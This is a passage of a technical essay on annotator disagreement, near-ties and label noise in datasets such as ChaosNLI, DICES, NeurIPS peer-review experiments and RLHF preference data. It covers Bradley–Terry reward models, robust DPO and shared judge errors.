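For ChaosNLI, the collection that VariErr drew its items from, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, gathered 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. The items come from three older datasets:

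| Source | Items | How the researchers chose them | Majority answer changed | A second panel of 100 reached a different majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 | Only 3 of 5 earlier labels agreed | 25% | 6% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | Only 3 of 5 earlier labels agreed | 32% | 14% |
| αNLI | 1,532 | The whole development set | 11% | 3% |

SNLI and MNLI use the same inference task as VariErr. In αNLI, judges read the beginning and end of a story and choose the more likely of two middles. In one example, the story begins with Uncle Jock unable to believe he is rich and ends a year later with him poor again. The judges split 48 to 52 between a middle where he spent his money on extravagant things and one where he managed his finances poorly.

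The fourth column mixes two effects. In one SNLI item, annotators judged whether a woman wearing headphones is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators said she definitely was, but 93 of the 100 new ones said the sentence leaves it open. If 7% of the annotator pool thinks she definitely is, at least three of five annotators will say so about 0.3% of the time. But SNLI's development set has about 10,000 items, so selecting the 3–2 splits will pick up flukes like this along with real near-ties. The old and new annotators may also have understood the task differently.

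The last column is more useful for measuring margins. Nie and colleagues had a separate group of annotators give 100 more labels to each of 200 randomly chosen items per source. Two panels of 100 rarely reach different majorities unless the pool is almost evenly split. If label probabilities are spread evenly around one half, the share of items with a label margin of 0.1 or less is about three and a half times the share of reversed majorities. For αNLI, six of the 200 majorities were reversed, which gives roughly 11%, but with so few reversals the true figure could be from 4% to 23%. The same calculation gives about a fifth of the SNLI items and half of the MNLI items, but it is rougher there because annotators chose among three labels.

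Massart's condition with any useful γ is therefore implausible for all three sources. Tsybakov's condition with α = 1/2 may well hold for αNLI, where near-ties seem to be about half as common as in a pool whose label probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. However, 100 labels per item are too few to rule out exact ties.

Nie and colleagues measure ambiguity by entropy, which is zero when all judges agree and rises as their answers spread out. Their histogram for αNLI is roughly U-shaped, with many items at both ends. The peak at high entropy is weak evidence of near-ties, because entropy hardly changes around an even split. With two answers, every item between about 32/68 and 68/32 falls in the top tenth of the entropy scale. If label probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 37% of items would fall there and less than 3% in the bottom tenth. Plotting the label margin avoids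 this distortion.

Careless clicking probably doesn't explain the near-ties. Annotators had to pass a test before they started, and one item in ten was a hidden check with a known answer. Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021), in *Distributed NLI*, checked 100 of the MNLI items by hand for labels that would be wrong on almost any reading. Only four items had more than ten such labels out of a hundred, and none had more than 16. That standard is lenient, and the people applying it had built the dataset. Still, removing ten bad labels from the smaller side of a 55/45 split leaves 55/35, so most of the disagreement remains. The near-ties are mostly items whose sentences people read differently.

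Only the αNLI results generalise to the dataset they came from, because the SNLI and MNLI items are the most disputed 15% or so of their development sets. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels each for 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the selected items. If a fifth of the selected SNLI items are near-ties, those items make up about 3% of the full development set. The MNLI near-ties make up about 8% of theirs. The true shares are somewhat higher, since some items on which the original annotators split 4–1 or 5–0 must be near-ties too.

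Replacing the hundred people with a language model's probabilities would be cheaper. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on ChaosNLI with seven open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Reasoning brought the models' probabilities closer to the human split in 19 of 21 comparisons. But when the researchers gave one model another model's reasoning, that reasoning almost entirely determined which answer got the highest probability, while the spread of probability over the answers depended mostly on the model that received it. On MNLI, the receiving model accounted for 83% of the variation in how well the probabilities matched the human split.

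So two models can give the same answer but quite different estimates of how divided people are. The models also matched the human majority on only 61% to 69% of the MNLI items, whereas a second panel of people matched it on 86%. Near-ties can't explain all of that gap. These were mid-sized models from 2025, and stronger ones may do better. Even so, a developer using a model's probabilities should first calibrate them against human labels from the right pool.

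### DICES: is this reply safe?

DICES comes closest to the ratings that AI developers collect. Aroyo and colleagues used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For the main part of the dataset, 123 raters in the United States each judged the last reply in all 350 conversations, answering 16 questions on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation. The researchers discarded the ratings of 19 people for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast, which left 104 labels per conversation.

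Overall, just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". These totals are consistent with very different distributions of the label margin. Raters could have unanimously labeled a third of the conversations unsafe, or they could have split evenly on two thirds of them. Anyone can plot the curve from the published ratings, with a standard error of about 0.05 per conversation, but there are two complications.

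The rule for combining answers can make a harmless conversation look ambiguous. A rater's verdict is "unsafe" if any of the 16 answers is yes. If raters clicked yes by mistake 1% of the time on each question, 15% of them would call a harmless conversation unsafe. At 4%, almost half would, even if none of them had any real doubt about it. A developer can check for this by plotting the label margins for each question separately.

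The same 104 people also judged every conversation. If they are a little stricter than the wider population, every estimate of η(x) will be too high, and adding more conversations won't correct that. Aroyo and colleagues had a good reason to use one panel, since it makes groups of raters easier to compare, but it limits what the data show about people outside the panel.

The researchers recruited the panel to be balanced by age and by race or ethnicity, not to match the US population. The panel's makeup matters because a pool can be evenly split even when each group within it has a clear majority. If 90% of one group and 10% of an equally large group call a reply unsafe, the pooled label margin is zero, but the margin within each group is 0.4. More labels from the mixed pool would not settle whether to label the reply unsafe, but choosing one group's judgment as the target would.

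DICES can reveal patterns like this across many conversations but not reliably in a single one. The panel includes 25 white and 21 Asian raters. If raters split evenly on a conversation, the two groups would have to differ by about 30 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even the pooled results depend on how agreement is measured. Latine raters agreed with each other most by a standard reliability statistic, but white raters agreed most by the share who picked the most popular answer.

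The clearest result is that the crowd's error rate depends on whose judgment is the target. An in-house safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five other experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. On 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on 4% it was the reverse. If the target is the experts' judgment, the majority label is wrong in all these cases, and a flexible learner trained on the crowd's labels would be wrong on about 34% of conversations. If the target is the crowd's own judgment, these disagreements don't count as errors.

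Neither figure applies to everyday chatbot use. The researchers chose adversarial conversations and aimed for an even mix of safe and unsafe ones, whereas most ordinary conversations are presumably harmless and easy to judge. A second part of DICES contains 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from raters in India and the United States, but these conversations come from the same adversarial source.

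### NeurIPS: expert judgement of research

Task C asks experts to read a long technical document and reach a verdict that they can't check against a known answer. Peer review is the most similar task that researchers have measured. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, has twice run experiments in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers.

In 2021, the organisers duplicated a random 10% of submissions and sent each copy to separate reviewers (usually at least three) and separate chairs, who didn't know that there was another copy. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field*, report that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. They would have disagreed on 35.1% if they had decided at random with the same acceptance rate. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected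 it about half the time. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that in the first experiment, in 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%.

Here the label is a committee's decision, so each paper has two labels. That isn't enough to choose between two very different accounts of what happened:

- **Coin flips:** 46% of papers are exact ties, and every committee would reject the rest.
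- **Occasional slips:** 13% of papers have an 87% chance of acceptance, and the rest have a 13% chance.

| | Coin flips | Occasional slips | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both committees accept | 11.5% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| The committees disagree | 23.0% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Both reject, or the authors withdraw | 65.5% | 65.8% | 65.8% |

Massart's condition fails on nearly half the papers in the first account. In the second, it holds with a comfortable γ of 0.37.

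Two labels per item still limit how common ties and near-ties can be. If an item has label margin m, two independent judges disagree on it with probability 1/2 − 2m². A disagreement rate of D therefore means that at most a share 2D of items are exact ties, and at most D/(1/2 − 2t²) have a label margin of t or less. At NeurIPS, at most 46% of papers were exact ties and at most 48% had a label margin of 0.1 or less. The same disagreement rate puts the lowest achievable error rate between 13% and 23%. A developer can get limits like these for any task by collecting one extra label per item.

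Other evidence from 2021 suggests that the truth lies between the two accounts. The chairs noted which decisions could have gone the other way. If a borderline decision counts as agreeing with the neighbouring verdict, disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0%, so the chairs recognised only some of the near-ties. On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite verdicts. Reviewers on a committee discuss the paper before the decision, so their judgments aren't independent, and their unanimity can't show that the label margin is wide.

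Cortes and Lawrence also adjusted individual reviewers' scores for how strict or generous each reviewer generally was. About half of the remaining variation came from differences between papers, and half from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. A simulation based on those figures predicted that a second committee would accept about 63% of the first committee's choices, but the actual figure was about half. The gap could have been chance, since each committee accepted only about 40 papers, but the 2021 experiment had nearly five times as many accepted papers and the figure was again about half. The simulation leaves out the discussions and the chairs' final decisions, which may add some inconsistency.

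The margins also depend on the threshold the organisers choose. If only papers chosen for a talk or a special mention count as a yes, one committee said yes to 29 papers and the other to 25, with three in common. They still gave the same answer on about 95% of all 882 papers, because both said no to nearly all of them. The threshold for a verdict like "the risk is low" similarly affects how many cases are close.

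High overall agreement can hide disagreement about rare warnings. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on more than 95% of papers, so the label margin must be wide on most of them. Yet a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other, so the majority answer for most flagged papers was probably "no concern". If some of those concerns were justified, a learner trained on the majority answer would miss them, even if the labels satisfied Massart's condition. The same problem is likely when reviewers look for rare signs of danger in safety evidence.

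Ushio and colleagues tried to measure the difficulty of peer review without duplicating papers. They applied isotonic calibration to 32,829 submissions to ICLR, another machine learning conference, using the reviewers' average score as the soft label and the final decision as the yes-or-no label. They interpret the result as the error rate of an ideal reviewer. But the decision rests largely on the reviews that produced the score, and a new committee would change both. The calculation therefore measures how closely decisions follow scores, and could give a low error rate even if a second committee would have decided quite differently.

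Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years later as a rough check. Scores had no significant correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers they traced (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05), but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones, although citations are a poor measure of quality and the accepted papers covered a narrower range of scores.

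The organisers chose the papers at random, so the 2021 disagreement rate should be within about 3 percentage points of the rate for all of that year's submissions. It is much weaker evidence about risk assessments, because conference reviewers don't compete for access to confidential evidence, they judge novelty as well as soundness, and they know that only about a quarter of papers will be accepted. To measure the margin for task C, a developer would have to give the same files of evidence to two or more review teams that don't confer. Two teams would be enough to put a rough upper limit on the share of near-ties if they judged a few dozen files.

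## Examine preference comparisons

Task B is to judge which of two replies is better. Developers use such comparisons to teach chatbots what people like. A standard formula links each comparison to a hidden quality score for each reply. If the formula is right, we can use it to work out how common near-ties should be, and so which noise condition holds.

### From comparisons to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see a prompt with two replies, A and B, and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any reply a score called its reward, r. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies with high rewards, while penalizing it for moving too far from its original behavior.

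The usual way to get from choices to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

| Reward gap, r_A − r_B | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rater prefers A | 50% | 60% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Only gaps matter, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing.

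The model makes the strong assumption that one number per reply explains everyone's choices. Under this assumption, odds multiply, so if raters prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by two to one, they must prefer A to C by four to one. A developer can test this by collecting many labels on all three pairs.

The formula also makes "noise rate" ambiguous. With a reward gap of 0.4, 40% of raters pick the lower-reward reply even if nobody has made a mistake. Some papers count those choices as noise, while others count only labels that were flipped afterwards.

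### How common near-ties should be

Under Bradley–Terry, the label margin depends only on the size of the reward gap. The margin is t or less exactly when

|r_A − r_B| ≤ ln((1 + 2t) / (1 − 2t)) ≈ 4t for small t

For example, raters split 60/40 or closer when the gap is at most 0.41.

Suppose the gaps have a probability density of at most p₀ near zero. The share of pairs with a gap between −4t and 4t is then at most about 8p₀t. Tsybakov's condition limits this share to a′ · t^(α/(1−α)), which is also proportional to t when α = 1/2. If the reward model is flexible enough to order every pair as the majority does, the excess risk then falls as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of comparisons.

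Massart's condition fails if the density of gaps is positive at zero, because some gaps are then arbitrarily small. Tsybakov's condition also fails if a fixed share of pairs are true ties. This could easily happen with chatbots, since one that is asked "What is 7 × 8?" twice may give the same answer in the same words.

Researchers often remove close pairs in advance. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) dropped pairs with similar quality scores from the UltraFeedback dataset, which cut it from 61,100 training pairs to 42,400. Filtering can restore Massart's condition, but the guarantee then covers only pairs that pass the filter.

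A margin condition can also apply to the best reply instead of a random pair. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume that, for most prompts, raters clearly prefer the best reply to any alternative. They bound the regret, which is the reward lost by choosing the reply that the learned model ranks first. If v is the mean squared error of the learned rewards, the regret is at most a constant times v^(1/(3−2α)), where a larger α means a stronger margin condition. Without the condition, the exponent is 1/3. With α = 1/2 and v = 0.0001, the condition lowers the bound from 0.046 to 0.01, ignoring constants.

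The assumption seems doubtful for chatbots, since changing one word of the best reply usually gives another that is just as good. This failure may be harmless, because choosing the other reply would lose almost no reward. The full bound for neural networks is also very weak when the input has many dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions and a reward function of ordinary smoothness, the regret bound shrinks roughly as n^(−0.001).

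According to *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024), noise in comparisons makes it impossible to learn to predict them for a broad, natural class of distributions, even when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Tsybakov's condition makes efficient learning possible again, but only if the features also have a well-behaved distribution.

### Do the gaps shrink as the chatbot improves?

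Developers often sample both replies from the chatbot they are training. If the chatbot becomes more consistent as it improves, more pairs will be near-ties in quality.

The best evidence on the size of these gaps comes from a single fixed model. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) sampled 300,000 pairs of replies from a small chat model and scored them with a much larger reward model, which stood in for human raters. It then drew labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of them favored the lower-scoring reply.

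If the gaps follow a bell curve, that figure implies a standard deviation of about 0.9, and about a third of the pairs would split raters 60/40 or closer. Only a fifth would if the label probabilities were spread evenly. But no people judged these pairs, and the result depends on the scale of the large model's scores.

Whether training shrinks the gaps depends on how it changes the spread in reply quality. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and the developer trains the chatbot to imitate the best of ten samples. The spread then falls to about 59% of what it was, and the share of near-ties in the example above rises from a third to roughly 55%. The penalty method used in RLHF would, in its ideal form, shift the same bell curve upwards without narrowing it. The effect on real replies is probably somewhere in between, since an answer to a simple question can only be so good. Testing this would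 require repeated human labels on pairs of replies from successive versions of one chatbot, and such data are hard to find.

As long as the gaps shrink without becoming exact ties, α stays at 1/2 and only the constant gets worse. Halving every gap roughly doubles the share of near-ties at a small cutoff. Detecting a reward model that orders a given set of close pairs wrongly then takes about four times as many comparisons.

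Developers can also choose pairs with larger gaps. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyzes comparisons built by picking the best of N sampled replies. In the reward a model learns from this data, the gap between two replies grows in proportion to N, apart from a bounded term. It grows fastest when many other possible replies fall between the two in quality. Larger gaps make the reward easier to learn, but the developer first needs some way to pick the best of N.

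### Why raters disagree

Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters split on a pair of replies because the two are about equally good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets with several human judgments per pair, mostly on requests from real users.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
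| What each rater did | Picked a reply, or a tie, and said how strong the preference was | Scored each reply from 1 to 5 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences both ways | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Preferences diverge if raters disagree about which reply is better and at least one has more than a slight preference. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues put them back.

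As with the NeurIPS committees, we can't tell from the rate of disagreement how many pairs are near-ties. With four raters per pair, raters would disagree on about 39% of pairs if opinion were split 88/12 on every pair, or if 45% of pairs were exact ties and the votes on the rest were unanimous. In either case, simple two-way labels would have a kappa of about 0.55 or more, so the measured 0.268 suggests more disagreement than either case would produce. Kappa is lower partly because some raters agree on the winner but not on how much better it is.

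To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then independently labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well (a kappa of just under 0.6).

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Task:** the prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| **Style:** length | 38% | 44% |
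| **Style:** format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| **Style:** aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| **Style:** complexity | 10% | 10% |
| **Refusals:** safety | 16% | 0% |
| **Refusals:** what the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| **Refusals:** one reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| **Refusals:** two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| **Errors:** false or broken content | 14% | 24% |

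The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements. For instance, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply was 356 words and the other 53, and raters disagreed about which was better.

By this account, most divided pairs are contested items, where people want different things. On more than a tenth of pairs, one rater strongly preferred A and another strongly preferred B. This supports that reading, because raters should mostly have weak preferences when two replies are about equally good.

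The percentages could be off by as much as ten points, though. Zhang and colleagues also inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters, so a rater who seems to prefer the longer reply may just have missed the mistake in it.

It is also unclear how firmly raters hold these preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare chatbot replies and then explain each choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as their choice, and 91% of the time they didn't object. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other reply, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

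Some participants may have noticed the switch and said nothing, and Wu didn't test whether participants would make the same choice again. Still, the result suggests that asking raters for reasons is a poor way to check their labels.

### Reward models on divided pairs

A reward model trained on evenly split labels should give both replies about the same reward, but Zhang and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, and tested them on 500 new pairs per dataset. One model, trained to predict average HelpSteer2 scores, put the two replies 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and a similar 1.34 points apart when raters had strong preferences both ways. The gap was 0.86 points when most raters called it a tie.

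Majority voting is partly responsible. If 70% of the pool prefers A, the majority of three raters prefers A 78% of the time, so a model trained on majority votes learns a larger gap between the two responses' scores than the pool's preferences justify. But training on every rater's label didn't solve the problem. With either kind of label, the size of a Bradley–Terry model's gap was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

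Zhang and colleagues therefore built a distributional reward model, which predicts a bell curve of rewards for each reply instead of one number. The mean represents how much people like the reply on average, and the spread represents how much their opinions differ. A gap near zero between two replies' rewards counts as a tie, a moderate gap as a slight preference and a large gap as a strong preference. Training matches the predicted mix of these judgments to the mix that raters gave. To find pairs that divide raters, the developer looks for a small difference in means and a large spread.

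They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. On MultiPref, it rose from 0.458 to 0.615, with no loss of accuracy in predicting which reply raters preferred. On HelpSteer2, the same method raised it from 0.482 to 0.582, and a variant that predicts the full spread of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648. Despite this improvement, a score of 0.615 means the model still ranks the agreed pair as more divisive almost four times in ten, so it can't replace repeated labels.

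Language models used as judges were just as decisive. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner for 73% of the pairs that raters agreed on and 76% of the pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite responses. Zhang and colleagues also used their own model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on such a judge. On 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge always favored the chatbots that complied. A chatbot would therefore lose to those chatbots even if its developer had deliberately made it refuse those prompts.

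### Guarantees for noisy preferences

Even random flips cause problems for Bradley–Terry. If every label is flipped with probability ρ below one half, most labels still favor the better reply on every pair, but the learned reward gaps shrink unevenly. With ρ = 0.2, a true gap of 2 looks like 0.99 and a true gap of 4 looks like 1.32. No gap can look larger than 1.39, because at least 20% of labels go the other way. The apparent gaps also don't add up. If A is truly 2 above B and B is truly 2 above C, the two apparent gaps sum to 1.98, but the apparent gap between A and C is 1.32, so no set of rewards fits all three pairs.

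Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for this. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, by treating the change in a reply's probability as its reward. Their version replaces the usual loss with

[(1 − ρ) · loss(label as given) − ρ · loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ρ)

This is the earlier loss correction for lenient and strict judges, with both flip rates equal. With n comparisons and d adjustable parameters, the loss in reward compared with the best chatbot is of order

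√(d/n) / (1 − 2ρ)

so noise multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², as it did for random classification noise.

The guarantee assumes that Bradley–Terry holds before the flips, that ρ is known and the same for every pair, and that the sample replies are varied enough to cover whatever the chatbot might need to learn. It also assumes a simplified chatbot in which training changes only the last layer. If training changes the whole network, the bound on the error no longer shrinks to zero. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) derives a similar correction for training a reward model.

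In a test on movie reviews, Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random. Ordinary DPO's average reward fell from 0.99 to 0.88, while the corrected version stayed at 0.99. The noise was the kind the method assumes, and the researchers had already removed pairs with a small reward gap.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a different guarantee, which requires no correction or knowledge of the flip rate. It studies two kinds of noise. In the ε-mislabelled model, every label flips with the same probability ε, which corresponds to ρ. In the ω-uncertain model, raters choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward gap divided by ω, so mistakes are most common on pairs with similar rewards. With a gap of 1, raters choose the better reply 73% of the time when ω = 1 and 56% when ω = 4.

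They prove that ordinary training, stopped after a limited number of steps, makes almost no errors on new items if the model's internal representations form two tight, well-separated clusters. One cluster contains the items where one answer is right, and the other contains the items where the opposite answer is right. With N training examples and a concentration c (higher means tighter clusters), the flip rate can be as high as

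1/2 − a term of order ((2 + c)/c) · √(log N / N)

If c = 1 and we ignore the constants, 1,000 examples tolerate a flip rate of about 25% and 100,000 tolerate about 47%.

Im and Li tested this by training Llama models on statements about an AI's own inclinations. Accuracy held up longer for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the clusters are far apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they are closer together. The statements are short and each has one of two answers, so the result may not carry over to pairs of long replies that differ in tone.

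They also expect the theorem to hold when the flip rate varies between items, using the average rate. That is reasonable if the variation is unrelated to the items' content. It would fail in the division example from task A, where the average flip rate is 13.5% but most judges are wrong about every division step.

In preference data, the flip rate probably depends on content. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes this as typical, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Xu and colleagues allow for it by giving each pair its own flip probability. They prove that training on noisy labels then leads to the same result as training on clean ones, provided the flip probabilities are accurate. They estimate these probabilities from features such as reply length, alternating between updating the estimates and updating the chatbot. Their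 proof that the estimates converge assumes that the chatbot already predicts true preferences correctly, which the estimates are supposed to help it do.

### What noise does to trained models

Early experiments suggested that only the amount of noise matters. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained small models on labels with three kinds of noise: random flips, Bradley–Terry choices, and errors in an imperfect reward model's scores. At the same noise rate, all three lowered performance by similar amounts. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%.

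Later work broadly agrees on random noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting 25% of labels at random lowered a reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark only from 84.3% to 80.4%. Corrupting all of them lowered it to 53.2%, about chance. Aouad and colleagues found that the reward a chatbot can gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The trend held when a third of the labels favored the worse reply, although the data fit it slightly less closely.

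Random label noise can shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores with little effect on its accuracy. Wu randomly swapped labels in a public dataset of chatbot comparisons and trained two reward models. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected replies halved at 16% swapped labels for the smaller model and at 33% for the larger one. At 10%, accuracy had dropped by only 0.9 percentage points. This roughly matches the Bradley–Terry model, in which randomly flipping a fraction ρ of the labels multiplies small gaps by about 1 − 2ρ, or one half at ρ = 0.25, without changing which reply scores higher.

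Smaller gaps matter when a developer relies on the rewards to choose between replies. Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 replies, then scored the picks with a model trained on unswapped labels. As the share of swapped labels rose, the benefit of picking shrank, and at 50% it vanished. Yet the model trained on 50% swapped labels still gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

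The pattern of errors matters much more once it makes the worse reply more likely to win on some pairs. All three kinds of noise in the experiments by Gao and colleagues leave the better reply more likely to win on every pair. Xu and colleagues simulated errors that depend on features of the pair, such as length, and flipped the label wherever the simulated flip probability was above 80%. The table gives a small model's accuracy on clean UltraFeedback pairs.

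| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Pair-by-pair correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Robust DPO, which assumes one flip rate for all pairs, ended up with below-chance accuracy. The pair-by-pair correction did far better, but the simulated errors followed the same kind of formula that it fits, and real raters' errors may not. Accuracy is also only one measure of performance. Ordinary DPO's win rate over the starting model fell only from 67% on the original labels to 64% with 40% of labels flipped. On a second dataset, the win rate fell from 87% to 27%.

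Wu found a similar contrast by swapping every label on a chosen 30% of pairs. Swapping the pairs with the largest reward gaps left most of the signal intact, while swapping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. The second result doesn't show that ordinary ambiguity is as harmful, because evenly split raters give about half the labels each way, whereas Wu made every label on the chosen pairs wrong.

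Errors on this scale also occur outside simulations. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months, and that fixing the ratings changed the preferred reply in nearly half of all examples. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examines human comparisons of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. In two datasets, 55% and 60% of the labels contradict the task's programmed reward, above the one-half limit in every random-noise guarantee. The paper attributes this to exceptionally noisy labels, but random mistakes alone would push the rate towards 50%, not past it. The raters may have been judging something else, such as how natural the movement looked, in which case the programmed reward is the wrong standard for checking their labels.

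### One reward for two groups

Suppose 60% of users prefer a brief reply, A, and 40% prefer a warm one, B. Everyone is sure of their own preference, but the reward model has no data on which group a user belongs to. With enough labels, the gap between the learned rewards for A and B converges to ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, the same as if everyone slightly preferred A.

The effect of that gap on the chatbot depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from its starting behavior. If the chatbot starts out giving each reply half the time, ideal training would make it give A and B in the ratio (0.6/0.4)^(1/β) to 1.

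| β | Share of users who get A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

With a weak penalty, the 40% almost never get the reply they want. Swamy, Dann and colleagues point out in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that an even split is worse, because a tiny error in the learned rewards then determines which half of the users loses out.

A developer could reasonably reply that this is the intended result. If the chatbot must treat everyone alike, always giving A satisfies 60% of users, while giving A 60% of the time satisfies only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If the target is what most people prefer, A is the correct answer. The objection applies only if the target is each user's own preference, and then the chatbot needs information about the user, as in the rude email example.

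However, a single reward doesn't always converge to the majority answer. Add a third reply, C, and suppose the 60% rank the replies A, B, C while the 40% rank them B, C, A. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry gives B the highest reward even though most raters prefer A to B, because B beats C every time while A beats C only 60% of the time. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

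More labels won't fix this, because no set of rewards can reproduce all three percentages. The n^(−2/3) rate doesn't apply either, since it relies on the assumption that the reward model can match the majority on every pair. The result also depends on which replies the developer happened to compare, since without C the reward model would favor A.

B may still be the better choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of users rank A last. A developer who wants a compromise might prefer B, and one who wants majority rule should prefer A, but neither should leave the choice to the mix of pairs in the dataset.

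When people fall into three groups, most may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. There is then no majority favorite, and no set of rewards can even order the replies correctly. Swamy and colleagues drop the reward model and train the chatbot by comparing its replies with one another. Their method looks for a mix of replies that no other reply beats on average. In a symmetrical cycle, that means giving each reply a third of the time. They prove that the method converges faster when one option beats every other by at least a fixed amount, much as a wide label margin speeds up ordinary learning.

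This solves cycles but doesn't help the 40%. If one reply beats every other by majority vote, the method always chooses it, so everyone gets A in both 60/40 examples.

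## Test whether judges share the same errors

Votes show how judges split on an item, but not whether the majority is right. Suppose every judge in the pool accepts the same invalid step in task A. The label probability is then 1, so the label margin is 0.5, the largest possible. If judges are this unanimous on every item, Massart's condition holds with γ = 0.5, and the learner can learn the judges' answers, including the wrong ones, with no more labels than it would need without noise.

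### Why more labels don't help

If every judge accepts a group of steps, the labels are the same whether the steps are valid or invalid, however many labels the developer collects. Any test that uses only the labels must therefore raise an alarm equally often in both cases. If it gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the judges are right, it also detects their error only 5% of the time when they are wrong.

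An 80/20 split could likewise come from good judges looking at valid steps or from misled judges looking at invalid ones. Estimating flip rates by comparing judges doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because it assumes that judges make mistakes independently.

AI judges sometimes all give the same wrong answer. Kohli had nine language models label 1,000 inference items from ChaosNLI and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9%). If the models had erred independently, almost none of the unanimous answers would have been wrong. A developer who sent an expert only the items the models disagreed on would have missed all 29 errors.

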